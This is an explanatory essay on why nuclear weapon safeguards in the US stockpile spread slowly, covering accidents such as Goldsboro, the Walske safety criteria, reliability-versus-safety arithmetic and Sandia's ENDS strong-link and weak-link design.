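# Delays in adopting nuclear weapons safeguards, their causes, and what they imply for AI policy

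## How nuclear weapons are kept from exploding by accident, and how to measure a delay

Nuclear weapons safety consists of the design features and handling rules that keep a nuclear weapon from exploding or scattering radioactive material when nobody has ordered its use. The United States set a numerical standard for this in 1968. By 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American weapons, had an electrical safety system that addressed the standard. Yet *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, reported that only about half of the country's nuclear weapons had that system in 1990. Explosives that resist fire and impact, and coded locks against unauthorised use, also took years to spread through the stockpile.

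Nearly all the public evidence on these delays is American, and much of it comes from one side of the argument. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens 2001) gives the fullest insider account (S2C is Sandia's shorthand for safety, security and use control). William Stevens spent three decades at Sandia and led the work on the electrical safety system, so he writes as an advocate as well as a witness. Most accounts of the military's reasons for moving slowly come from people who disagreed with them.

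### The parts of a sealed weapon

Three parts of a nuclear weapon matter for accidents. The core, or pit, is made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A shell of conventional explosive surrounds it. A firing circuit connects a power source to detonators on the explosive. In an intended detonation, the circuit fires all the detonators at once, the explosive squeezes the core evenly from all sides, and a nuclear chain reaction starts. In a hydrogen bomb, the resulting nuclear explosion sets off a second, much larger stage.

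In the first American weapons, the core travelled separately. A crew inserted it by hand, or later with a motor-driven mechanism, only when preparing for an attack and usually in flight. With the core outside, no fire or crash could cause a nuclear explosion, and Stevens describes this protection as absolute rather than a matter of probability. From the mid-1950s the laboratories moved to "sealed-pit" weapons, in which the factory permanently sealed the core inside the explosive. The new design used scarce nuclear material more efficiently. According to *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), it also needed less maintenance and suited a military that wanted weapons ready at short notice. But everything needed for a nuclear explosion was now inside the weapon all the time, in storage, on trucks and aboard bombers.

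Three things can go wrong with a nuclear weapon. In an accidental nuclear detonation, the core undergoes a chain reaction that nobody intended. Plutonium dispersal can happen without a chain reaction, if the conventional explosive goes off or the weapon burns and releases fine plutonium particles, which can cause cancer in people who inhale them. Unauthorised use is a detonation that someone causes without permission, and it can happen even when every part of the weapon works properly. These problems need different safeguards, since a better switch in the firing circuit does not stop a fuel fire from spreading plutonium, and a fire-resistant explosive does not stop a thief or a rogue officer from using the weapon.

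A nuclear weapon could detonate by accident in two ways. Stray electricity might reach the detonators through the firing circuit, so that the weapon fired much as its designers intended. Or a bullet, a fall or a fire might set off the explosive directly, without the circuit. One-point safety protects against the second kind of accident by requiring that explosive set off at any single point produce almost no nuclear yield. Weapons can meet this requirement because an explosion that starts at one point pushes the core sideways instead of squeezing it evenly. The 1968 version of the rule allowed at most a one in a million chance of a nuclear yield greater than the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The rule also required that this protection come from the nuclear design itself and not from an added safety device.

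One-point safety assumes that an accident will set off the explosive in only one place. Stevens acknowledges that the chance of it starting in two or more places is above zero, but says that design specialists agreed to disregard it as too small. Until the late 1980s, computers could model a lopsided explosion only in two dimensions. The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that when three-dimensional models became practical, they showed a greater risk of unintended nuclear detonation for some warheads than the designers had believed. An unchanged weapon could therefore pass its safety review and turn out years later to be less safe than the review had found.

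### Who designed the weapons and who held them

Two parts of the government were responsible for the stockpile. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, designed and built the weapons through its laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore handled the nuclear parts, and Sandia handled most of the rest, including the electrical system. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over this work in 1975, followed by the Department of Energy in 1977. The Defense Department stated what each weapon had to do, bought the aircraft and missiles that carried it, and kept the finished weapons at its bases.

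An agreement of January 1953 divided responsibility for developing and producing nuclear weapons between the agencies. It did not address safety, because crews at that time were supposed to install the core only in wartime. Within a few years weapons were being sealed with their cores inside, so that reason no longer applied, but according to Stevens the agreement stayed essentially the same.

Under this arrangement, a laboratory could find a fault and design a fix but had no power to install it. In the late 1950s, Sandia concluded that the control box used to arm bombs from inside an aircraft was too easy to operate, because it took only two simple switch movements, and redesigned it. The military services, which had to buy and fit the new box, declined to pay. The bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, received it only after a standoff. Nobody denied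 that the new box was safer, but the two sides disagreed about how much priority to give the expense.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

Donnell counts 32 accidents in which the conventional explosive of an American weapon detonated or burned, or in which radioactive material escaped. None produced even a partial nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories identifies four accidents that led to design changes: Goldsboro in 1961, Bunker Hill in Indiana in 1964, Palomares in 1966 and Thule in 1968. At Bunker Hill, a bomber slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, and parts of the five weapons aboard burned. The other three involved B-52 bombers on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed aircraft in the air so a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground.

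On January 24, 1961, a B-52's right wing failed structurally and the plane broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Five of the eight crew members survived. Two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, fell from the wreck. Newspaper accounts such as the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) described each bomb as 260 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

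Sandia's investigation established what happened next in some detail, and part of it appears in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), published by the National Security Archive at George Washington University. As the aircraft broke up, lanyards pulled out the first bomb's safing pins, as they would have in a deliberate drop. This freed a generator that supplied the bomb with power. The parachute opened, a battery came on, and the bomb went through its normal arming steps as it fell. It landed almost intact. It did not detonate because the arm/safe switch stayed at "safe" throughout.

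The second bomb's parachute did not open, so the timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The impact turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts needed to carry the current.

How close the accident came to a nuclear explosion has been disputed ever since. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said a few years later that the country had escaped "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a note headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) reproduces his conclusion that one simple low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The National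 Security Archive adds that the same type of switch had failed in other incidents.

The switch worked as designed, however. Nothing in the accident reports matches McNamara's phrase, which suggests that two wires happened to miss each other. The fuller versions that the National Security Archive (2022) has since posted confirm that the first bomb failed to explode because its switch was at "safe". The second bomb's indicator read "armed", but the bomb had no working high-voltage supply and no intact switch contacts, and it was not close to detonating.

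The two camps mostly agree on the facts but differ over whether one working barrier is enough. Several safeguards on the first bomb were meant to hold until it was dropped on a target, but falling out of a disintegrating aircraft released them just as a bombing run would have. Only the switch remained, so the chance of a 4-megaton explosion in North Carolina was roughly the chance that the switch would fail in a violent break-up. The second bomb showed that a crash could at least turn the switch's indicator the wrong way. McNamara's description was wrong in its details, but Jones had good reason for alarm, because a safety case is weak when it depends on a single part that nobody designed for a crash, even if that part works.

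Goldsboro is also a small early example of delay. General Thomas Power, who commanded the Strategic Air Command, wrote a letter in February 1959 complaining about the lanyards and proposing other arrangements, though largely for operational reasons. By the time of the crash, a program to remove the lanyards was under way. Stevens writes that Sandia had designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to the accident, and that kits were already in the supply line for the Air Force to install. After the accident, the government took this type of bomb off deployment until the retrofit, meaning the installation of the change in weapons already in the stockpile, was complete. Stevens knew of no procedure, then or later, for checking whether retrofits reached the weapons on time.

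In January 1966, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs broke up after a mid-air collision over Palomares, in southern Spain. Seven airmen died. Three of the bombs fell on land, and the fourth was lost under the sea for several months. The conventional explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and spread plutonium over a farming area. In 1968, another B-52 crashed onto the ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, killing one crew member, and the conventional explosives in all four of its bombs detonated. Both sites needed large clean-ups. The United States ended airborne alert by armed bombers that year.

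One-point safety held in both accidents, as the explosive detonated in six bombs without producing any nuclear yield. But nothing in those weapons could keep the explosive from going off in a crash and spreading plutonium. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned in 1958 that a crash involving a sealed weapon could scatter plutonium beyond the blast area and force an evacuation. In the same period, a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation approached zero.

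Above all, the accidents undermined designers' assumptions about how broken weapons behave. Donnell describes how designers had assumed that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud. They had no tests to support this. When Sandia tested wiring, circuit boards and safety switches under accident conditions, the parts behaved unpredictably, and some short circuits created new electrical paths towards the firing system. A single accident could also combine fire, crushing, shock and stray current, in any order. Engineers call such conditions an abnormal environment. A weapon exposed to one need not work afterwards, but it must not detonate.

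### Three measures of delay and a disputed starting date

Much of the disagreement over the nuclear record comes from mixing several intervals that are all called "delay". Three measures distinguish them, each starting on the date someone identifies a risk. Time to a fix ends when engineers have a workable design. Time to first use ends when the first weapon with that design enters service. Time to full coverage ends when the last weapon without it is retrofitted or retired. Research and engineering determine most of the first interval. Production schedules strongly affect the second, and the third depends largely on what the owners of old weapons are willing to spend and give up.

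The end points for measuring the delay in adopting the electrical safety system are fairly certain. Sandia had the design in 1972, the first bomb with the system entered the stockpile in 1977, and some weapons still lacked it at the end of 1990. It is much harder to determine when the delay began.

Concern about the safety of sealed weapons began almost as soon as they were introduced. In February 1957 a board of officers under Navy Captain William Klee began examining 14 weapon projects that used the new design, and within seven weeks it had made 18 recommendations. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed putting locks on the weapons and making wider use of sensors that keep a weapon from arming outside its intended flight. In February 1959 Sandia, with help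 from the other two laboratories, issued its first general survey of weapon safety. Carl Carlson, the survey's main author, had to collect accident records from reluctant military services. He put the chance of a weapon going off spontaneously, without human error, at one in a hundred million, and gave much of his attention to human causes such as mistaken arming, sabotage, or an officer acting on impulse.

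A second survey, the Sandia Corporation's *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), came out nine months after Goldsboro and was more explicit about accidents. It sorted the hazards into four classes: spontaneous equipment faults, faults caused by the surroundings, human error, and deliberate unauthorised acts. The second class covered faults caused by fire, shock, crushing, and the combinations of these that occur in an aircraft crash. The survey suggested that parts that disable themselves would probably protect better in severe accidents than a row of switches, an idea that became central to the 1972 design.

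On this evidence, the risk had been documented by 1961 at the latest. But Robert Peurifoy, who became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and pressed for retrofits for the rest of his career, held that the laboratory's senior managers did not recognise the danger of accident conditions well until 1968. He had worked on drafts of the 1961 survey, so he was in a position to know. Stevens, who saw that survey through to publication, similarly writes that weapon designers did not fully appreciate the accident threat for another six years.

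The survey stated that the probability of a detonation caused by accident conditions could never be assumed negligible, but called this probability "relatively small", given what engineers already knew and the effort going into learning more. Its section on deliberate misuse was far more urgent. A manager who read the survey in 1961 would have been more worried about saboteurs and weapons stationed with allied forces than about fires. Listing a hazard is weak evidence that an organisation has understood the risk, especially when the same list ranks it low.

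There is still a case for measuring the delay from the earlier date. The low ranking rested on untested assumptions, and the tests that later overturned them mostly involved burning and crushing components to see what happened. In the Goldsboro crash, a bomb had already gone through most of its arming sequence. If an institution has a written record of a hazard and has had a near miss on its own territory, the years in which it fails to investigate are arguably part of the delay.

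| Possible starting date | What happened | Time to a fix (1972) | Time to first use (1977) | Time to full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Klee's board reviews sealed weapons | 15 years | 20 years | over 33 years |
| 1959 | First Sandia survey | 13 years | 18 years | over 31 years |
| 1961 | Goldsboro; second survey names fire and crash | 11 years | 16 years | over 29 years |
| 1968 | New numerical standard; managers accept the risk, by Peurifoy's account | 4 years | 9 years | over 22 years |

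For the risk that a fire or crash might arm a weapon, the most defensible years to start measuring the delay are 1961 and 1968. Counting from 1961 includes the years when Sandia and the Defense Department had the information but did not understand what it meant, while counting from 1968 measures how fast they moved once they had accepted the problem. The engineers took eleven years to reach a fix by the first count and a respectable four by the second, so the choice matters a great deal for judging them. It matters much less for full coverage, which took more than two decades either way.

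## The conflict between a weapon that always works and one that never fires by mistake

Safety devices spread slowly through the stockpile partly for a technical reason. A part that can stop a nuclear weapon from going off in a crash can also stop it from going off in a war. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, calls this the "Always/Never" problem, because a weapon must always work when its owners want it to and must never go off otherwise. Weaver names this perceived trade-off and overconfidence in existing designs and procedures as the two obstacles that held back safety work. The trade-off is real, and in at least one case a safety device disabled many deployed warheads. But the size of the trade-off depends on how designers build and arrange the devices, and much of the resistance to new safeguards had other grounds.

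### Functional reliability and safety reliability

Functional reliability is the probability that a weapon works as intended when someone with authority orders its use. Safety reliability is the probability that it does not detonate when nobody has ordered its use. A single switch in the firing circuit affects both, because it has to close in an attack but stay open in a fire. A switch rusted permanently open would make the weapon very safe but useless. Replacing the switch with a plain wire would make the weapon more likely to fire when ordered, but also more likely to detonate by accident.

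American designers worried about duds first. In the 1940s there was enough uranium and plutonium for only a few bombs, so each one had to work. According to Stevens, Los Alamos aimed for a failure rate below one in 50,000. Some parts were ordinary products with high failure rates, such as clock timers from household ovens, so the designers fitted duplicates. By the early 1950s material was more plentiful, and a joint committee of civilian and military experts relaxed the goal to one failure in 100. The committee also acknowledged that nobody could verify a weapon's reliability without using it in war.

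Before sealed weapons entered service, the government had decided to accept one dud in 100. It later set a limit for accidental detonation in a crash or fire that was 10,000 times stricter.

### The Walske criteria

The safety requirements for the earliest sealed weapons set the acceptable chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000. By the mid-1960s a typical requirement was one in a million, but it did not specify whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. The ambiguity bothered Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Defense Department's link to the Atomic Energy Commission. If the figure applied to each weapon, a critic could multiply it by a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons and announce a one in 100 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. Stevens writes that no official could have accepted that politically.

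Walske consulted Sandia's engineers, who told him that they had been designing for one in a million per accident. He kept that figure for accidents and chose a much lower one for everyday conditions. At one in a billion per weapon, the same multiplication gives one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile. Walske issued the two limits in March 1968, and a rule on one-point safety followed in April. The House Armed Services Committee panel reproduced the texts, which set these limits:

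- **Normal conditions:** at most a one in a billion (10⁻⁹) chance of premature nuclear detonation over the lifetime of each weapon.
- **Accidents:** at most a one in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of premature nuclear detonation per accident or exposure to an abnormal environment.
- **One-point safety:** the rule described earlier, with its one in a million limit for detonation at any one point and its ban on relying on a safing device.

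The first two limits apply until the weapon receives the signal that begins arming or, for a missile warhead, until launch. Walske set a looser minimum standard of one in 10,000 for the period between launch and the final arming signal.

These limits leave out several risks. The first two cover malfunctioning components in a weapon that has received no signals except those for monitoring and control, so they don't cover a saboteur who supplies the right signal. The accident limit doesn't account for how often accidents happen. If an air force doubles the number of armed bombers it flies, it roughly doubles the risk, even though every weapon aboard can still meet the standard. As late as 1990, there was still no numerical limit for plutonium dispersal.

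Walske did not expect his standards to conflict with other goals, and the people he consulted apparently agreed. His 1968 covering letter said that, judging from informal discussions with the laboratories, the standards would not increase development time or costs. That was too optimistic, since meeting the accident limit with any confidence took a new electrical system.

### The arithmetic of adding devices

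A simple model shows how much functional reliability a safety device costs. Suppose that a weapon without safety devices works with probability R₀. Designers then put k devices in series, so that a firing signal has to pass through all of them. Each device closes on command with probability r. The weapon works only if everything in the chain works, so its functional reliability is

R = R₀ × rᵏ

Each device also has some probability q of failing to block a false signal in an accident. The false signal reaches the detonators only if all the devices fail. If their failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, the probability that they all fail is

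P = qᵏ

The House Armed Services Committee panel reported that a single strong link, the modern type of safety switch, isolates the warhead to better than one part in a thousand across a very broad range of accident conditions, so the table uses q = 0.001. The other two values, R₀ = 0.98 and r = 0.995, are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon.

| Devices in series (k) | Probability that the weapon works when ordered | Probability that a false signal gets through |
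|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.975 | 10⁻³ (one in a thousand) |
| 2 | 0.970 | 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) |
| 3 | 0.965 | 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) |

Because r is close to one and q is close to zero, each extra device produces only about five more duds per 1,000 weapons but makes an unsafe failure 1,000 times less likely. The panel therefore concluded that a weapon needed two independent strong links to meet the accident limit. Donnell says Sandia's more general rule is to have at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions.

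Designers who want to avoid duds do the reverse and put parts side by side. If either of two parallel switches can pass the firing signal, the chance that both fail to close is only 25 in a million (0.005²). But a false signal can now get through if either switch is wrongly closed, so the accident risk doubles to about two in a thousand. Duplicate parts made the first bombs dependable, but putting duplicate safety switches in parallel would have made a sealed weapon less safe.

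### Common-cause failure

The one in a million figure depends entirely on the assumption that the devices fail independently. A common-cause failure is one in which a single event defeats several devices together. Suppose that 99% of each device's failures are its own, and that the remaining 1% come from a cause that defeats both devices at once. The probability that both fail is then

(0.99 × 0.001)² + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

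This is eleven times the accident limit, and the 1% of failures with shared causes accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third switch with the same weakness lowers the risk only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and adds another five duds per 1,000 weapons. Beyond two, more switches of the same kind make the weapon less reliable and hardly any safer. Better switches help only a little. With switches that fail half as often (q = 0.0005), the pair would meet the limit only if shared causes produced no more than about 0.15% of failures.

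In an accident, a single cause can often defeat several safeguards at once. A fire heats every switch in the weapon, and an impact can crush the compartment that holds them all. At Goldsboro, the break-up of one aircraft released several safeguards that were supposed to act separately. Short circuits can also defeat more than one safeguard. Stevens explains that insulation charred in a fire can conduct electricity. Current that bypasses one open switch may also bypass the next.

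Engineers can reduce the problem by making the devices respond to different things. In the system that Sandia designed in 1972, one strong link closes on a coded input from the operator and the other on motion that matches the weapon's flight, so the same stray signal is unlikely to close both. A fire could still damage both, so the system also has a weak link that fails before the heat can defeat them. But every addition makes the weapon more complex, and Weaver notes that independence becomes harder to achieve as complexity grows.

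The one-point safety rule had a similar problem. Discussions of an earlier version of the rule in 1967 revealed that detonation at one particular point on the explosive had about a one in 1,000 chance of producing a nuclear yield. Defenders of the design could argue that an accident was unlikely to set off the explosive at exactly that point. If the chance of that was also one in 1,000, the combined chance was one in a million and the weapon passed. Stevens considers this a good example of the problem with multiplying probabilities, because errors in any term carry through to the result. The first number came from tests and calculations, but the second was a guess about future accidents. If the weak point was on the side most likely to hit the ground, the true figure could be many times higher. The 1968 wording closed this loophole by applying the limit to detonation at any one point.

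Experiences like this made Sandia's safety engineers suspicious of very small calculated probabilities. Military contractors sent them analyses that usually put the chance of an accident at one in ten billion or less, although no accident records could support such numbers. In one exercise, Sandia's staff drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove with about as many switching functions as an early nuclear weapon, and used the laboratory's fastest scientific computer to search for ways it could fail. There were far too many to check. The House Armed Services Committee panel concluded that it is physically impossible to confirm risks of one in a million or one in a billion for every contingency. The Walske criteria are therefore best understood as design targets, because nobody can confirm by measurement that a weapon meets them, even though an obvious flaw, such as having only one switch,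 can show that it doesn't.

### The W47 warhead

The clearest case of a safety device stopping weapons from working involved the W47, the warhead of the Navy's submarine-launched Polaris missile. Miller, Brown and Alonso, who describe the case in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987), all worked at Livermore, the laboratory that designed the warhead.

Livermore had not yet made the W47 inherently one-point safe when the United States entered a moratorium on nuclear tests that lasted from 1958 to 1961. The laboratory could not develop an inherently safe design without tests, so it added a mechanical safing device that had to complete an arming movement before the warhead could work. Other weapons had used such devices successfully, and the designers were confident in this one.

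After the warheads entered service, parts of the mechanism corroded. When inspectors sampled the stockpile, the mechanism failed to complete its movement in many of the warheads. Miller and colleagues write that "a large fraction" of all W47s would have been duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. Their account of the W47 doesn't give a percentage or the year of the discovery. Livermore found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so it replaced the warhead's primary, the first of its two nuclear stages, with one it knew was one-point safe, and confirmed the new design with a nuclear test.

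In the model's terms, corrosion had sharply lowered r. If half of the devices had stuck, a weapon with R₀ = 0.98 would have worked only 49% of the time. This was also a common-cause failure, but it affected functional reliability. When duds occur at random, a commander can compensate by aiming two warheads at an important target. This helps much less when all the warheads have the same ageing part, because two old ones are likely to fail together.

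Miller and colleagues had a reason to tell this story, because they were arguing against tighter limits on nuclear testing. The W47 suited their case, since a halt in testing had led to the makeshift solution and a test had cleared the replacement. But the failure was embarrassing for their own laboratory, which makes the basic facts easier to believe.

The W47 shows that the worry about safety devices was justified, but it is weak evidence that safety must reduce reliability. The mechanism was a substitute for a safer nuclear design that Livermore could not test at the time. When the laboratory could finally install such a design, the new design provided one-point safety without a moving part. The warhead then no longer needed the mechanism, which contained the corroding part that had caused the duds.

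Ageing caused poor performance more often than safety devices did. It is the most common performance problem in Miller and colleagues' list of 15 weapon designs that needed nuclear tests after deployment to identify or resolve a problem. The W45, a warhead for several smaller weapons, gave half its expected yield in a test that simulated ageing. The W80 cruise missile warhead gave a small fraction of its expected yield in a cold test just before deployment, even though non-nuclear tests at low temperature had shown no problem. In the W68, a later submarine warhead, the explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators.

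The 1968 rule on one-point safety excluded mechanical fixes like the W47's from new designs. In 1990, the House Armed Services Committee panel thought this exclusion was worth reconsidering. It suggested that keeping the plutonium physically apart from the explosive until arming might improve safety enough to justify any added weight or lost reliability.

### Why duds are easier to see than accident risks

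The laboratories regularly took weapons out of the stockpile and examined them, which is how they found the W47's fault. A widespread defect is hard to miss this way. If half the warheads in a stockpile are duds, a random sample of ten will contain at least one dud 999 times out of 1,000.

The risk of an accidental detonation is very hard to observe by comparison. Donnell's count of 32 serious accidents without a nuclear explosion is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each accident had carried a one in 1,000 risk of a nuclear explosion, 1,000 times the Walske limit, there would still have been a 97% chance of seeing none. Even at a risk of one in 50 per accident, that chance would have been just over half. The accidents also involved different designs under different conditions, so they are even weaker evidence about any particular weapon.

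Testing does not solve the problem either. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million, an engineer would have to put about three million weapons through representative accidents without a failure. Donnell adds that even this would not be adequate, because nobody can specify all the accidents that might happen. Safety has to come from the design, and the argument that a weapon is safe rests on understanding how materials behave.

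Reliability is easier to measure than safety, but it is also partly a matter of judgment. According to Miller and colleagues, a weapon usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests over its development and service life. Ten tests are far too few to reveal a fall in reliability from 98% to 97.5%. Engineers can test the switch separately, but they need about 600 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it works 99.5% of the time. A large loss of reliability is therefore easy to detect, but the small loss that a good safety device causes is difficult to detect, and a one in a million accident risk is impossible.

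The two kinds of failure also affect different people. A dud may leave one of a commander's targets standing, while doing without a safety device will most likely cause no accident. Stevens notes that military assignments and senior Defense Department appointments tend to be short, so a small risk spread over decades will rarely lead to an accident during one person's time in the job. An officer could therefore resist a new switch without being careless about safety, because the switch made daily work harder and the disaster it was meant to prevent would probably not have happened anyway.

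Official policy was supposed to correct for this. According to Miller and colleagues, the Defense Department ranked nuclear safety first among its requirements for a warhead, followed by size and weight, protection against plutonium dispersal, and then operational reliability. Preventing an accidental nuclear explosion therefore officially took priority over avoiding duds. But a 1984 Defense Department directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which can be read to mean that the military requirements are fixed and safety must fit around them. The House Armed Services Committee panel found that modernisation programmes had given safety less priority than yield, payload and range.

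Sandia's own principles may have contributed. According to Stevens, one of them is that a design should get no credit for exceeding the agreed safety threshold, and that competing designs that meet it should be judged on cost, size and weight. This is sensible when engineers can measure whether a design has reached the threshold, but otherwise it encourages them to stop as soon as the calculation gives the required answer. The panel instead proposed requiring those who want to deploy a weapon to prove it safe, rather than accepting a lack of evidence of danger.

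### Reliability, readiness, performance and money

People who say that safety makes a weapon less effective may mean that it reduces reliability, readiness or performance. Lower reliability means that more weapons fail when used. Lower readiness means that weapons take longer to prepare, or that fewer are available at a given moment. Lower performance means less explosive yield, a shorter range or fewer warheads for the same weight. Safety work also takes money and time away from other projects. Only the loss of reliability is the Always/Never problem, and engineers can often trade it for one of the other drawbacks.

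Suppose the weapon in the model has two separate firing channels, either of which can set it off, with three safety switches in each. With the same illustrative values, the weapon works 97.98% of the time, almost as often as it would with no safety switches, and the probability that a false signal gets through is about two in a billion. Both figures are better than with a single switch. However, this design needs six switches instead of one, along with extra wiring, space and weight. The calculation also assumes independent failures, so a real weapon would not do as well. Even so, the result means that the conflict between "always" and "never" depends partly on how much room and money the designers have.

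Sometimes a change in design removes the conflict. In 1958, Sandia proposed adding motion sensors to the warhead of the Jupiter missile, so that nobody handling the warhead on the ground could set it off by applying electricity to its connectors. The sensors would have closed the arming circuits when the missile slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. An Army project officer raised the legitimate concern that they might interfere with the Army's own arming equipment at the most critical moment of the flight. Stevens, who worked on the project, recounts that the engineers turned the sensors around so that they responded to the launch instead. The Air Force's safety study group endorsed the idea. According to Stevens, the Army never accepted that the sensors were needed and had seen them as competing with its own equipment, which also sensed the missile's motion. His account is only one side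 of the story, but it suggests that rivalry over who designed what outlasted the technical objection.

Readiness was often the larger concern. For years the Navy's safety specialists insisted that a nuclear weapon should have a removable part, which the local commander could keep until the weapon was needed. This safeguard is simple and effective, but someone has to put the part back before the weapon can be used. The Navy eventually found this delay intolerable for missiles on submarines. Batteries are another example. Crews had to charge the batteries in early bombs before use, and the charge lasted less than a month. In the mid-1950s Sandia introduced batteries that stayed inert until an electrical pulse set them off and then supplied power immediately. These made weapons much quicker to use, but also kept a source of power inside the weapon at all times.

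A lack of safety can also reduce readiness, in which case the commander and the safety engineer have the same interest. The B28 hydrogen bomb was about to enter service in 1958 when a review of test data raised doubts about its one-point safety. Miller and colleagues report that production and delivery slowed drastically and that the Strategic Air Command suspended missions in Europe during a period of high international tension. The laboratories then switched to a safer design that they could support with data from an earlier test. Without that data, the bomb would have remained under severe operating restrictions.

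Performance losses were harder to eliminate, because redesigning the switches could not fix them. Insensitive high explosive gives only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a warhead that uses it has to be heavier or less powerful, and a heavier warhead can shorten a missile's range.

Schedules and budgets worked against safety even where the engineering was straightforward. In the mid-1950s, a Sandia engineer named Delmar Olson had production problems with a safety switch for a new bomb. Robert Poole, the vice president for development, told him that the schedule could not slip. Stevens took this to mean that management would accept some loss of safety to avoid a delay. Olson's group fixed the switch in time. The House Armed Services Committee panel described the 1972 electrical safety system as "relatively simple and inexpensive" and saw no technical reason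 to delay putting it in the rest of the stockpile. Older weapons had gone without it largely because the improvement programme had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new ones. Weaver writes that the weapons laboratories, like the military, were reluctant to take on the drastic and expensive work of refitting weapons already in service.

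## Electrical safety devices and the cost of refitting old weapons

Sandia called its 1972 electrical safety system enhanced nuclear detonation safety, or ENDS. New bombs carried it within about five years, but most weapons already in the stockpile did not get it. Sandia's safety engineers wanted to retrofit the most exposed of these weapons, but the Defense Department preferred to wait until new weapons replaced them. This preference probably caused more of the delay than the price of the parts did.

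### How ENDS works

Safety switches of the 1950s typically had a small motor that ran on 28-volt current from the aircraft. Until the motor turned, an air gap in the switch kept the firing signal away from the detonators. But the motor would run on 28 volts from any source. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) notes that in a fire, that voltage can fairly easily reach the switch by accident. Weaver also mentions human causes, such as a crew member who bumps the control or plays with it out of boredom.

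ENDS starts with a barrier around the parts that a nuclear detonation needs, such as the circuit that fires the detonators. Designers call the enclosed area the exclusion region. The barrier works as a Faraday cage, a conducting shell that keeps outside electricity from reaching what is inside. It still needs openings, because an intended detonation requires energy from outside.

Strong links cover the openings in the barrier. Each is a rugged mechanical switch that forms part of the barrier until it receives a particular pattern of pulses, called the unique signal. *The unique signal concept for detonation safety in nuclear weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the signal as a way to communicate the intent to detonate unambiguously, in a form that an accident is very unlikely to imitate.

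The pattern often has 24 steps, each with two possible forms, so random pulses would have about a one in 17 million chance (1 in 2²⁴) of producing the right one. But stray electricity in a burning aircraft is more likely to be steady or repetitive than random, so engineers also check that the pattern does not resemble signals that occur naturally or in common equipment. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives the example of a 440-volt, three-phase signal, which designers should avoid because many commercial power supplies use it.

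Most strong links allow only one attempt. After a wrong step the mechanism locks, and further pulses cannot close or reset it. A steady current that would have closed an old motor-driven switch therefore jams a strong link. According to Weaver, the weapon does not store the signal until the crew deliberately arms it, so a short circuit inside the weapon cannot release the signal.

No barrier survives every fire, and for this reason ENDS includes a weak link. The usual choice is the capacitor that stores the energy for the detonators, which designers build from materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel sprinkler head does. Let t_w be the time at which the heat permanently disables the weak link, and t_b the time at which it first opens a path through the barrier or the strong links. The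 weapon stays safe as long as

t_w < t_b

In a fuel fire, the wiring outside the barrier might char and send current to the strong links, which stay open because the current doesn't carry the right pattern. As the fire continues, the capacitor melts. If the barrier then gives way, the stray current reaches a circuit that can no longer fire. Engineers only have to predict the order in which a few well-understood parts will fail, not how hot the fire will get or how long it will last.

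The capacitor reliably fails before the strong links only if both are in the same fire. Plummer and Greenwood acknowledge that in the first generation of ENDS the capacitor was not always close to the strong links, and that a local hot spot could defeat a strong link before the capacitor failed. The detonator cables were another weakness. They had to leave the protected enclosure to reach the explosive, so an accident that exposed them could bypass the strong links. A second generation, developed in the early 1980s, moved one strong link to the detonator. This link holds a small explosive pellet out of line, so the detonator cannot set off the main charge until the correct signal rotates the pellet into place.

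### Tests on burned and crushed circuits

Stevens became head of Sandia's new nuclear safety department in 1968, and a small group under the engineer Stanley Spray set out to find a better design. Stevens recalls that the group had worked out the combination of barrier, strong links and weak link by mid-1969 and briefed the Defense Department on it by late 1970. By his account, the idea is about three years older than the usual date of 1972, by which time tests had shown how badly the existing circuits could malfunction.

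Stevens wanted a design that did not depend on calculated probabilities. He pictured laying the safety parts on a table, stating how each would behave in an accident, and inviting sceptics to prove him wrong. Nobody could do this for the older circuits, because their designers had relied on untested assumptions.

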